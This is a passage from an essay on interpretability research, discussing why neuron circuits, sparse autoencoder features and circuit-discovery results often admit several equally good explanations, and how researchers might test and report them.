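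Language models are too large for such a count, but it is possible to test every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Yavuz replaced the group's activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check them by generating text. Still, an analyst who stopped after finding one subset would not have known about the other.

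### Autoencoders that depend on the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

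Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, and larger ones shared only 30% on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia latents still appeared in just one autoencoder. Some of these had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses features that people would find meaningful.

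These autoencoders may not be equally good answers to one question, because training may have stopped at different imperfect solutions, as Paulo and Belrose suggest. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) proved that an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. In their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, so more data removes some of the disagreement. Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder at 5 million tokens, so measuring it hardly revealed the difference in latents.

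Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

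The unstable latents' vectors also lay in much the same subspace across seeds, although the individual vectors differed. In a plane, for example, one run might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the plane. An analyst could report the plane with some confidence, but could not confidently assign a meaning to either axis.

Even with a stable dictionary, an activation can have more than one explanation. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two latents may be active at once. The activation (2, 1) is then both 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents active. It also proves that separate runs will nearly agree if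 reconstruction is accurate, latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular vectors, and the combinations of latents are varied enough.

On artificial data, a design based on this theory produced a 99.7% overlap between the latents active in two runs. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested, but the overlap was only 37.5%, slightly below the 39.8% of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The researchers attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training the design.

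### What decides which explanation appears

Papers on circuits usually present a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues collected examples in which researchers write about discovering "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the circuit found depends on the analyst's settings. It applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and varied seven settings, including the ablation method and the score used to judge a circuit. Every option came from published software.

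Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how large the circuit was. Two circuits picked at random had different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) referred to the early layers, and the next most common (28%) referred to the late ones. When the score, the most influential setting, was held fixed, 59% of pairs still differed. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size by their layers alone, 27% of pairs differed, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits did contain information about the network.

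This is strong evidence that settings determine what an analyst reports, but weaker evidence that the rival circuits fit equally well. Changing the ablation or score changes the question, so two different circuits can both be correct answers. A reader told only that GPT-2 does the task "in its early layers" cannot know that a different circuit might be correct under a different ablation or score.

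An explanation selected by a method's assumptions may still be true. For example, an analyst who assumes linear mixtures will recover the right factors if the mixtures are linear. But when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, any reason to prefer the reported one has to come from the assumption that selected it. This gives no reason to doubt the points on which all the explanations agree.

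### Four kinds of failure

Unstable or misleading explanations don't all come from non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Results vary by chance, or the analyst omits a statistical correction | Active voxels in a dead salmon | More data, more seeds, corrections |
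| Misspecification | Even the best allowed explanation fits badly | A flat line through a parabola | Allowing other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "A only" and "B only" | Allowing fewer explanations, or asking more questions |
| Mismatch with the claim | The method measures something other than what the analyst claims | A probe reads a property that the network ignores | A different measurement or a narrower claim |

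Allowing more kinds of explanation reduces misspecification but may make the explanation non-identifiable. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted alignment maps shows the extreme case.

Yavuz's study also found that setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for new ones. This shows that the model needed the neurons, but not that they store facts about capitals. Giving them their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

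Non-identifiability has two sources. One is having too few constraints, as when u1 and u2 explain the pictures as well as size and position do. More pictures won't help, but a justified restriction on the allowed explanations can. The other source is redundancy, where a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. A restriction can then exclude the only complete explanation. In the network with two copies of X, for example, choosing the smallest circuit excludes "A and B".

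An extra intervention resolves that case. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. This rules out the "B only" circuit, which doesn't include A and so predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A only" in the same way.

### The true algorithm and the simplest one

A realist would say that several explanations fit equally well because the tests are too weak, and that there is still a fact about which one is correct. On this view, a network is a fixed program that implements a particular algorithm, and the aim is to find it. Realists also have more reason for optimism than neuroscientists do, because they can read every activation in a network and repeat any intervention exactly.

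*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but points out that a realist needs identifiability more than anyone, since a true algorithm is of little use if the evidence can't distinguish it from false ones. Also, even though the weights are definite, they may not have a single best summary. "NAND" and "NOR" both accurately describe the unit with three levels of activation once the boundary is stated. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

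Scientists usually choose the simplest theory when several fit equally well, and this has worked well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts simplicity as a legitimate restriction on explanations. But simplicity often doesn't single out one explanation. Swapping A and B leaves the two-copy network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation, as when Olah's sparse transcoder replaced three real computations with one memorised input.

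Richer interventions are the most convincing reply to the argument. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Feucht and colleagues used such interventions well when they moved sums between tasks to distinguish ordinary addition from movement around a circle. But they already knew which two hypotheses to compare. In a large network, an analyst may not know the rival hypotheses, and a backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts. Passing a demanding causal test doesn't single out one explanation either, since all 159 mappings in the XOR network had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

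### Agreement between methods

If several methods produce the same explanation, it seems unlikely to be an artifact of the methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, trace this idea to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". They stress that the methods must not be prone to the same kinds of error, and that they may all agree and still be wrong.

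Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each method supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false. Support from one method raises the probability of the claim to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the methods err independently, support from both raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 90%. If they always give the same answer because they share an assumption, the probability stays at 75%.

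Many apparent confirmations in interpretability are closer to the 75% case. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP agree on x1 × x2, but they share a baseline and the requirement of completeness. Latents that reappear in all of Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders have been tested against a change of seed, but not against a change of sparsity penalty or encoder. Feature absorption would also reappear across seeds if the penalty favoured it in every run. Agreement between a sparse autoencoder and an intervention that doesn't use its dictionary would be stronger evidence.

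Schuster and Boge add that each method should first explain related cases consistently on its own. This is a sensible minimum, but a method that always fits a straight line will meet it easily.

### Judging explanations by their use

A pragmatist can accept everything so far and deny that it matters, because to a pragmatist an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the network. Two good explanations are then no more troubling than two good maps of a city. Paulo and Belrose take this position on autoencoders, whose latents they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Méloux et al. think this view also settles the dispute between Makelov et al. and Wu et al., because a direction that reliably changes the output is useful whether or not the network normally uses it.

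This works only when someone has tested the explanation on the task it will be used for. "A only" predicts the two-copy network's output perfectly, but if an engineer relies on it to remove the behaviour and disables A, B will still produce it. An experiment on B would have prevented this mistake, which has practical consequences if the behaviour is dangerous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that tests of usefulness need null models and estimates of uncertainty.

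Some uses of an explanation require analysts to agree on it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale argues that a circuit is poor evidence for such a document if a second competent analyst, using the same tool with different but reasonable settings, would submit the opposite explanation.

Another option is to ask a useful question that has a single answer even when the explanation doesn't. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work the same way without specifying how they work. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they change parts of each model that don't affect the task and check whether each model is more similar to its own altered versions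 than to the other model.

The method was tested on networks built to implement six known algorithms, and it gave high scores to pairs with the same algorithm. Pairs with different sorting-based algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored only 0.01. The method also separated GPT-2 from Pythia models on the task of naming Mary or John, in line with earlier studies of their circuits. But the method requires specifying which parts don't matter, and for the language models this information came from those same studies, so the agreement is not fully independent.

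### Reporting a set of explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that when a question isn't identifiable, researchers should report all the explanations that fit, together with the assumptions that define the set. For the two-copy network tested only by ablation, they would report that either unit is sufficient and that the test can't show whether the network uses one or both. This answer is less satisfying than "A only", but it suggests what to test next.

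For autoencoders, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting both the reconstruction error and how stable the features are across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues build new autoencoders from latents that recur across runs. After brief extra training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. For circuits, Mahale suggests accepting a statement only if at least 80% to 95% of reasonable settings produce it. The most common statement about GPT-2 came from only 41%. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it depends on which settings count as reasonable, and including many similar settings could push a poor statement over it.

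The computation needed to find rival explanations varies a great deal. Resampling the inputs can reuse stored activations, and Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets because there were only 12 neurons. Comparing autoencoders across seeds takes much more computation, because each seed needs its own training run. The set of explanations may also be too large to use directly. With 45,543 labelled circuits, the analyst has to summarise what they share and where they differ, and choosing the summary takes judgement too. Listing every candidate is impossible in a large network, so a published set will be incomplete, and readers need to know how the researchers searched for rivals.
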